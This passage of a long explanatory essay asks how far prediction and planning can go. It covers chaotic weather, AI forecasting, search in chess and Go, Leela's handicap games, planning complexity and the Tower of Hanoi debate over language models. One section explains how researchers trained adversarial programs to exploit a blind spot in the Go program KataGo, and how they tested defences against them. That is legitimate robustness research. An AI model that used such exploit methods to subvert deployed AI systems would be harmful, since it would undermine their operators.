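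Forecasters can also mistake the limit of a method for the limit of the atmosphere. Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* mentions a hurricane specialist who had written that path prediction might have reached its limits, but later called the performance of DeepMind's model potentially revolutionary. The model also forecasts a storm's strength well using squares 28 km wide, although meteorologists had assumed that this required much finer detail. Nobody fully understands why 28 km is enough. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' explanation, that such models learn the average effects of detail missing from their data, may be part of the answer.

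### Predicting averages

Forecasters can look further ahead if they give up predicting particular days. No one can say whether it will rain in Chicago on a given afternoon next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer there than January.

Ordinary AI weather models are not built for long-range forecasting. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year. Some became numerically unstable, some drifted away from realistic weather, and some stopped reproducing the seasons correctly. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matches the leading physics-based system and does better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an AI model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather,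 then trained a second model on it to make long-range forecasts in a single step. The second model's skill is also comparable to that of a leading conventional system.

Slow changes in the ocean make some forecasts possible months ahead. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) quotes the head of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, as saying that the agency predicted the year's very strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, months in advance. El Niño tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, and NOAA gave a 55 per cent chance of a quieter season than normal. Detailed numbers were harder to predict. According to *Atlantic Season Ends With Just 1 Hurricane* (Rio Times, 2026), NOAA forecast 8 to 14 named storms and 3 to 6 hurricanes in May, and the season produced 10 storms and one hurricane.

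Even averages can be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that some chaotic systems have several long-term patterns of behaviour, and tiny differences at the start determine which one the system settles into. In others, the averages change chaotically.

### Does a short horizon mean a low ceiling?

Heninger and Johnson conclude that some skills have a low ceiling, meaning that even a mind with unlimited computing power could not be very good at them. They accept that a superintelligence could be far better than humans at many other tasks. Their main example is predicting chaotic systems in detail over the long term, and these systems may include some human behaviour.

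The pinball essay for AI Impacts makes a stronger claim, that you cannot plan a strategy that works consistently if you cannot predict what will happen. Critics replied that pinball is a counterexample. The best players can keep a ball in play for a very long time by catching it with the flippers, aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and keeping it away from the parts of the board where its path is chaotic. Heninger describes this strategy too, and treats it as a way of working around the limit. But the calculation limits only how far ahead anyone can predict a ball that nobody touches. It doesn't limit how many points a player can score, which is the object of the game.

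The argument would also apply to people. Humans cannot predict the weather a month ahead either, yet they grow crops, fly planes and build cities. Anyone claiming that a superintelligence could do little more would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable parts of the world.

### Controlling what you cannot predict

John von Neumann, who helped develop the computer and computer weather forecasting, is often quoted as saying that we will predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. The wording seems to come from the physicist Freeman Dyson's memory of a talk around 1950, so von Neumann may not have put it that way.

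Chaotic systems can be easy to control because small pushes have large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method for doing this. A chaotic system keeps passing close to regular cycles that it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. The controller waits until the system is near one of these cycles and then makes tiny corrections to keep it there. Experimenters soon used the method to make a chaotically wobbling metal ribbon move in a regular rhythm.

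The corrections have to arrive quickly, and pinball shows how quickly. Suppose an electromagnet can push Heninger's ball sideways just before each bounce, and that errors grow exactly fivefold between bounces. With a camera accurate to 0.1 mm and pictures that are one bounce old, each push leaves an error of up to 0.5 mm. This grows to 2.5 mm by the next bounce, when another push removes most of it. The ball can stay among the disks indefinitely, even though the same camera could predict only three bounces of an untouched ball. Older pictures make the task much harder:

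| Age of the picture | Largest error to correct, camera accurate to 0.1 mm | Largest error to correct, camera accurate to 0.001 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bounce | 2.5 mm | 0.025 mm |
| 2 bounces | 12.5 mm | 0.125 mm |
| 3 bounces | 62.5 mm (too late) | 0.6 mm |
| 4 bounces | Too late | 3 mm |
| 5 bounces | Too late | 16 mm |
| 6 bounces | Too late | 78 mm (too late) |

The strength of the magnet also matters. If it can move the ball by only 1 mm, the first camera is not good enough even with pictures one bounce old, while the second is good enough with pictures up to three bounces old. Better measurement, faster reactions and stronger pushes can therefore partly replace one another. But a camera a hundred times more accurate makes up for only about three bounces of delay, for the same reason that it extends the forecast by only about three.

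Hurricanes are much harder to push. A typical one releases heat at around 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, more than a hundred times the rate at which the world generates electricity. Chaos might amplify a push as small as a butterfly's wingbeat enough to divert a hurricane a month later, but it would amplify the errors in the forecast at the same rate. If the push is smaller than those errors, nobody can tell which way it will send the storm, so nobody can work out when to apply it.

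In the early 2000s the meteorologist Ross Hoffman used simulations to look for the smallest changes to the atmosphere that would steer a hurricane away from land. In one simulation, temperature changes of up to about 2°C and small changes in the wind moved the path of Hurricane Iniki away from the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Warming a layer of air 100 km square and 500 metres deep by 2°C takes about 10¹⁶ joules, roughly the electricity the world generates in an hour. Someone would need a forecast good enough to identify the right places over the ocean, and a way to deliver the heat there.

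Delay is less of a problem here, since satellites can photograph a storm every few minutes and errors in its path take many hours to grow. The main obstacle is the power needed to push the storm, and greater intelligence would help only by finding places where a smaller push is enough or by building better equipment. A superintelligence that wanted to protect a coastal town would probably do better to strengthen the town's buildings years in advance, which does not require predicting any particular storm.

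## Looking ahead in chess and Go

Chess and Go lack most of the difficulties of weather forecasting. Both players can see the whole board, the rules fix what each move does, and there are no dice. A computer with enough time could work out the best move in any position, so the only obstacle is the number of steps this would take.

### The game tree

A game tree starts from the current position and has a branch for each legal move, then a branch for each reply, and so on until every line of play ends. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, a number called the game's branching factor. If a game lasts 80 half-moves (40 turns for each player), the tree contains 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, lines of play.

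Minimax is the standard rule for choosing a move from such a tree. The computer labels each finished game as a win, loss or draw for White and works backwards. A position is worth as much as White's best option if White is to move, and as much as the option worst for White if Black is to move. No program can follow the whole chess tree, so programs stop at some horizon and estimate who is ahead, for example by counting pieces. A program that stops just after its queen takes a pawn may miss that the opponent can now take the queen.

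Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax but skips much of the tree. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees at least a draw and is now considering another. If the first Black reply examined wins by force, White can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies. In the best case, when the program examines the best moves first, a search d half-moves deep with b options at each turn examines about b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly estimates the work needed to solve a game as roughly the square root of the size of its tree.

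For chess, the square root is still more than 10⁶¹. A trillion positions are enough to look about 8 half-moves ahead without pruning and 15 or 16 with perfect pruning. A machine 100 times faster can look x half-moves further, where 35^(x/2) = 100:

x = 2 ln 100 / ln 35 ≈ 2.6

In Go, where the branching factor is about 250, the same machine gains only 1.7 half-moves.

### Boards of any size

A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*, list what theorists have proved about deciding who can force a win when the board can be any size. The answer depends on how the rules prevent endless games:

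| Game | Rule against endless play | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | None | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chess | Draw after too many moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess | No position may repeat | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go | Japanese rules | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go | Chinese rules (no position may repeat), given a compact record of earlier positions | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go | Chinese rules, given only the current position | Unknown |

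EXPSPACE contains the problems solvable with exponential memory. Banning repeated positions makes every game finite but can make the problem harder, because whether a move is legal then depends on every earlier position.

Tournament chess lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If that limit grows only polynomially with the size of the board, chess has a fast algorithm only if P = PSPACE. Theorists doubt that P = PSPACE but have not disproved it. The unconditional proof that chess is hard applies only without such a rule.

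The proofs also use strange positions. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, who proved the first result in the table, admitted that players "would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions" from any reasonable start.

None of these results applies directly to the ordinary board. Chess on 64 squares has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, so in principle a program could look up the best move in a finished table. At one byte per position, the table would need around 10²¹ times the world's total data storage. Such a table is impossible in practice, but a program might still be able to play perfectly without one.

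A large number of possibilities does not by itself make a game hard. Fraenkel gives the example of nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Even moderately large games of nim have more possible moves than chess, but a player can win easily by writing the pile sizes in binary and, whenever possible, leaving an even number of 1s in each column. From piles of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to take two counters from the pile of 3. Nobody knows a comparable trick for chess or has proved that none exists for the ordinary board.

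### Solved games and endgame tables

*Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) distinguishes several meanings of "solved". A game is weakly solved if someone knows the result of perfect play from the start and a strategy that achieves it. It is strongly solved if the strategy also works from every position that can arise. A weak solution can leave out most of the game tree, because it needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves.

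Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, proving that perfect play leads to a draw. Othello is a larger game, with about 10²⁸ positions and 10⁵⁸ possible games. In 1994, Allis called the chance of solving it in the near future "extremely remote", and thought that solving it in the coming decades would require discovering a new structure in the game. In *Othello is Solved* (2023), Takizawa used alpha-beta search to prove by computer that perfect play in Othello also leads to a draw.

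Perfect play in chess is known only for endings. A program builds an endgame table by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards, one move at a time, to find which positions lead there. A game starts with 32 pieces, but ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that the tables for all positions with up to seven pieces, kings included, take up more than 18 terabytes, and that each extra piece has multiplied the size by over 100. Lichess, a free chess website, describes a table that covers some eight-piece endings.

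### How AlphaZero avoids the explosion

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It won its chess matches against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, even though it examined tens of thousands of positions a second and Stockfish examined tens of millions.

Its neural network gives two outputs for any position. The policy assigns each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the value estimates who will win. The program uses both to build a small part of the game tree, in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

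Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier passes reached through that move, and P is the probability the policy gives the move. N is the number of earlier passes through the position, n is the number of those that chose the move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have gone well so far, and the second favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. After a few hundred or a few thousand passes, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

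The policy reduces the number of moves the program considers at each turn. Looking eight half-moves ahead with 35 options at each turn means about 2.3 trillion lines of play, but with three plausible moves at each turn there are only 6,561. The value lets the program judge a position without playing it out, so it doesn't have to search as far ahead.

Humans use both shortcuts. Allis reports that Marion Tinsley, the world checkers champion, knew the outcome of many positions that a program could resolve only by searching 50 or more half-moves ahead. Networks can learn similar judgements. A fortress in chess is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can never break, and ordinary search can miss one because nothing decisive happens within the moves it examines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a network finding the only move that reaches such a draw and correctly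 evaluating the position.

AlphaZero's training makes the network and the search improve each other. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes this training for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses the same method. The network's policy output learns to match how often the search chose each move, and its value output learns to predict who won. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

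### Playing with little or no search

Chess ratings follow the Elo system. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 476 points gives 94 per cent.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of moves in 10 million human games. The network rates each legal move and plays the best one, without following any line of play. Against humans on Lichess it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The researchers also ran a tournament to compare AlphaZero and Leela with and without search:

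| Program | Policy alone | Comparing each legal move by value | 400 passes of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |

Search still adds 440 Elo points to the better of Leela's search-free versions, enough for an expected score of 93 per cent against it. But this search uses 400 passes, a tiny number compared with the trillions of positions in even a shallow full search.

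Two versions of Stockfish in the same tournament show the benefit of choosing where to search. One spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds in total for a typical position. The other could divide 1.5 seconds among the moves in any way, and was rated 224 points higher.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network also plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. These networks may do some of their looking ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found signs of this in an earlier Leela network, although *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* argues that the network's learned preferences for certain moves can override this look-ahead.

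Ruoss and colleagues' network plays chess without search, but its training data came from search. It learned from 15 billion Stockfish evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. The network compresses these results into a form that works on new positions, much as AlphaFold compresses decades of laboratory measurements.

### Better than humans, but how close to perfect?

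Lichess lists Stockfish's rating as 3639 and Leela's as 3623 in season 21 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, held in 2021. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882 in 2014. Taken at face value, the 757-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of nearly 99 per cent against Carlsen at his best.

But engines earn their ratings against other engines, so those ratings may not be comparable with human ones. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs there. Even if the true gap between Stockfish and Carlsen were only 476 points, Stockfish's expected score would be 94 per cent.

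The distance to perfect play is harder to measure, because nobody knows the right move in most positions. Regan (2010), in *Can We Solve Chess One Day?*, distinguishes great chess, which computers already play, from perfect chess. The best engines draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced openings. The draws suggest that these engines rarely make a losing mistake. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, even a perfect player might not beat them often. A superintelligence would then have little to gain in an even game of chess, however much computing power it had.

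### Giving grandmasters a knight, a rook or a queen

One way to measure a program's remaining advantage over humans is to give the human extra material. If the program starts without its queen, every move loses against perfect play, so minimax gives no good reason to prefer one move over another. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* describes a better aim, which is to choose the moves that give a fallible opponent the most chances to go wrong.

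Leela's handicap versions do this approximately. They first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume that its opponent is weaker. Volunteers then trained networks for particular handicaps, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes these networks as much stronger.

The results below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*:

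| Leela gives up | Opponent | Time for each player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
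| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Several grandmasters tried the last of these challenges, but only Xiong beat Leela overall. Nakamura also drew a match of even faster games in which Leela gave up a queen with nothing in return.

Leela usually wins by keeping the position complicated. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it at rook odds with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores above 90 per cent. Players who lost typically let the advantage of the extra rook shrink gradually and then made one serious error.

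Extra thinking time helps the human a great deal. Leela moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem even though its opponents had 90 minutes. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that human players at rook odds are about 600 rating points stronger in slow games than in blitz. By its estimate, a slow match would be even against a human rated about 2400 at rook odds, or about 2600 at knight odds. The grandmasters who lost heavily at rook odds in blitz had an average rating of 2714, so by this estimate they would be favourites in a slow match even if Leela gave up only a knight.

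Better lookahead can therefore make up for a large material disadvantage, but only because the other side makes mistakes. A player with an extra queen who never made a serious error would win however far ahead the opponent looked. The break-even points apply to one program on home computers at the end of 2025, so they are not limits on what is possible. The Leela Chess Zero project expects the handicap versions to improve much faster than ordinary chess engines.

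### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, uses AlphaZero's method and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network as often as needed but had no access to its internal workings. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

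The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting well above human level. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

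KataGo's results improved only slowly as it searched more. When it searched 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of the games. The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so an error about the ring persists until the search goes deep enough to find the capture.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

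Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each. All the win rates here are against programs searching 65,536 positions a move:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training games. The original attacker stopped working, but a new one won 56 per cent of its games against the strongest network of May 2024.
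- The researchers alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42 per cent of its games against the last defender.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. A new attacker won 78 per cent of its games.

The third result makes it unlikely that the network's design causes the failures. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training does. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

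As Wang and colleagues point out, perfect play in Go is intractable, so KataGo was bound to have weaknesses. But beginners can quickly learn to defend the ring, so this weakness did not come from the difficulty of the game. Complexity theory implies that a fast player must make some mistakes on large enough boards, but it doesn't predict which mistakes, or whether an opponent can find them. Takizawa's Othello program has no such weakness from the starting position, because the proof covers every possible reply. KataGo's judgement has no guarantee outside the kinds of positions it trained on, and an opponent can deliberately steer the game into unfamiliar ones.

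The attackers could practice without limit against a copy of KataGo that never changed, an advantage that an opponent of a superintelligence might lack. Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against any one fixed attack. But KataGo doesn't learn between games unless someone retrains it, so the same trick can beat it again and again. A human who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for it in the next game.

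## Carrying out long plans when outcomes are uncertain

Outside board games, actions can fail and part of the situation is usually hidden. A warehouse robot may drop the box it has to deliver, and it may not know which shelf the box is on until it looks.

A plan is a list of actions chosen in advance, such as a robot driving to shelf A, picking up the box and taking it to the van. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, so it also covers what to do if the box is missing. There are far more policies than plans. With three possible actions at each of ten steps, the robot has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible plans. If it also gets one of two readings from a sensor after each action, a policy must name an action for every possible sequence of readings so far. That makes 1,023 choices and 3^1,023 (about 10⁴⁸⁸) possible policies.

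The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It lists the possible states of the world and the available actions, with the probability that each action turns one state into another. It also gives the probability of each observation and the reward for each action. The agent can't see the state, so it keeps a probability for every state and updates them after each action a and observation o:

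b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the chance that the action turns s into s′, and O is the chance of the observation if the new state is s′. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the box being on shelf A or shelf B. Its scanner detects a box 90 per cent of the time when one is there, and gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time when none is. If the scanner finds nothing on shelf A, the probability that the box is there falls from 50 to 11 per cent.

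### How hard planning is in theory

| Problem | Difficulty | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | The agent knows the state, and actions never fail |
| Actions can fail, but the agent sees the state | Polynomial time | The input lists every state separately |
| Hidden state, limited number of steps | PSPACE-hard | The limit is no larger than the number of states |
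| Several cooperating agents with hidden state | NEXP-complete | Each agent sees different things and cannot freely share them |
| Hidden state, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable | The answer must be exact |

Tom Bylander proved the result for classical planning in 1994. Planning is hard because a short description can define a huge number of states. A hundred facts that can each be true or false describe 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. But a very long plan can still be easy to work out. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a short rule gives every one of them.

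When the agent can see the state, its plan needs only one action for each state. If the state is hidden, the best action depends on everything the agent has observed so far. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning with a hidden state is PSPACE-hard, even when the input lists every state.

NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P, so no fast general algorithm exists for planning with several cooperating agents, whether or not P = NP. The problem is hard because each agent must choose actions that fit whatever the others might be seeing and doing. If the agents can share all their observations instantly and freely, they can plan as a single agent, and this extra difficulty disappears. Copies of one AI on a fast network could come close to sharing observations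 this way.

The last result, by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon, is that no algorithm can always determine whether an agent with unlimited time has a policy that reaches a goal with more than a given probability. An approximate answer is possible if later rewards count for less. If each reward counts 1 per cent less for every step of delay, ignoring everything after step 1,000 changes the total by at most 0.004 per cent of its maximum.

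### Large problems that planners can solve

Jussi Rintanen's planner, which solved the satellite-scheduling task mentioned earlier, also solved a benchmark problem about directing aircraft on the ground at an airport. The problem has 14,770 facts that can be true or false and 13,840 possible actions. The planner turns it into a logical formula with variables for the facts and actions at each time step. The formula's clauses are conditions that a valid plan must satisfy, such as that an aircraft must be at a junction before leaving it. According to figures Gwern quotes, the planner used a formula with 108 million clauses to prove that no plan could work in 65 time steps, then one with 141 million clauses to find a plan that took 85.

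In this benchmark, the aircraft always carry out every instruction correctly. When actions can fail, a planner can sample some of the possible futures, much as AlphaZero explores only part of the game tree. In 1999 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng described a method that simulates each action a fixed number of times, then does the same from each resulting state. The number of samples does not depend on how many states exist, just as an opinion poll needs about the same number of people in a large country as in a small one.

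The computation required depends heavily on how many steps ahead the planner looks. With five actions and ten samples of each, every step multiplies the work by 50, so a trillion samples reach only about seven steps ahead. Later methods concentrate samples on the most promising actions. In 2010, David Silver and Joel Veness used one to play a version of Pac-Man with hidden information and about 10⁵⁶ states.

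Sampling methods need a sufficiently realistic simulator, and they can miss rare disasters. If an action ends in disaster once in 1,000 times and a planner simulates it 100 times, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the simulations will show the disaster.

### How errors accumulate

Finding a good plan is only part of the task, because the agent also has to carry it out. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete without a mistake with probability s is

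H = ln s / ln p.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can be very valuable. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that any mistake ruins the task.

| Reliability of each step | Steps with an even chance of no mistake |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

An even chance over 1,000 steps requires a reliability of about 99.93 per cent.

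Checking for mistakes makes a long plan more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time checks its work, notices nine out of ten mistakes and redoes those steps. About one step in 1,000 is then left with a mistake, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37 per cent to 90 per cent.

Subgoals help even more on long tasks. If an agent attempts 1,000 steps, checks the result only at the end and starts again after any mistake, it will need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it instead checks its work and saves its position after every ten steps, it will complete each block in about 90 per cent of attempts, and the whole task will take only about 1,100 steps on average. With these checks, the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than exponentially.

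This works only if the agent can recognise a failure and return to an earlier position. A robot that doesn't notice it has dropped the box will drive to the van without it. An engineer cannot retry a rocket launch with the same rocket. If a plan contains 20 irreversible steps, each 99 per cent reliable, its chance of success cannot exceed 82 per cent. Rehearsals and simulations can make those steps more reliable, but only if they resemble the real thing closely enough.

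### Rewards that arrive only at the end

Long tasks are also harder to learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that this can fail when the only reward comes at the end. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps.

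Suppose an untrained agent has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a dead end at each step. It finishes a ten-step task in 35 per cent of attempts, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from, but it finishes a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts. A batch of 1,000 attempts at the longer task will probably contain no successes, and when every attempt gets a reward of zero, the rewards don't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

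Barak and Edelman note that AlphaZero avoided much of this problem because chess has few legal moves and a program can return to any position and try something else. The real world can't be reset this way, but much valuable work takes place on computers, where a program can often restore a saved copy of its surroundings. Trainers can also reward intermediate progress, or start with short tasks and gradually lengthen them. An agent that has learned to keep its chance of hitting a dead end to 0.1 per cent per step will finish the 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time, so practice on short tasks can make long ones learnable.

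None of these methods works well for a goal such as running a profitable company for ten years, because each attempt takes that long and early signs can mislead. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year. The model compared 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issue. Anyone can judge the newsletter immediately, but it takes a year to learn whether the plan worked.

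### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models could carry out long sequences of moves (*The Illusion of Thinking*). They gave four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to "reasoning" models, which write out their working before answering. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves respectively. Near that point the models also wrote less working, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

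Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus model, argued that Apple's test had measured the ability to type out long answers. Some models recognised the pattern but stopped early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also found that Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution when there were six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the test counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure.

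Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles but defended their main result. A 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution to a 12-disk puzzle, and the models failed well before that. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Removing the randomness from one model's choice of words did not prevent the collapse.

That last test rules out bad luck in sampling, but a model can make occasional slips even without random sampling. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. The models received a rule that uses each move's number in binary to determine which disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The pattern of failures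 fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate can also produce what looks like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. At 99 per cent reliability per move, a model would solve 73 per cent of five-disk puzzles, 28 per cent with seven disks and less than 1 per cent with nine. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports abrupt declines on nine kinds of puzzle, using models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and interprets them as a sign of pattern matching instead of genuine reasoning. This does not follow for the Tower of Hanoi, because the paper's own formula for accumulating errors predicts a sharp fall. Its other puzzles, such as Sudoku and graph colouring, can require real search, so the number of possibilities may matter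 more there.

But a constant error rate does not fully explain the Apple results, because mistakes seem to become more frequent in longer puzzles. At a constant rate, a model that makes its first mistake around move 40 should solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple tested, solved nearly all of them.

### Why models make more mistakes as they go on

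Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. Each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but among those that answered without written reasoning, even the best made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

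The researchers then edited the conversation to include wrong totals. The more mistakes the earlier turns contained, the more likely the model was to make another. Larger models also showed this effect, perhaps because they are trained to continue text in the style of what came before. Models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy:

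| Model | Additions in one turn | Implied reliability per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The values in the last column come from the formula above, assuming independent errors. GPT-5's accuracy per step is at most 0.05 percentage points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's, yet GPT-5 can do five times as many steps. A model can partly avoid accumulating errors by adding the numbers in groups, so the figures may not apply to tasks where every step depends on the one before.

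### A million steps without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly from Cognizant AI Lab, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special reasoning abilities, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They made a separate request for every move and gave the model only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. With this setup, the error rate per move stayed about the same however many disks there were, which supports the idea that long answers had caused much of the earlier trouble.

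For each move, the program collected answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For 20 disks, this gives the following chances of completing the whole puzzle without a mistake:

| Lead required (k) | Model right 99% of the time | Model right 99.9% of the time |
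|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | Practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

The team required a lead of three. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the total computation for s steps grows as s ln s. Asking for several moves at a time would make the computation grow exponentially with the number of moves per request.

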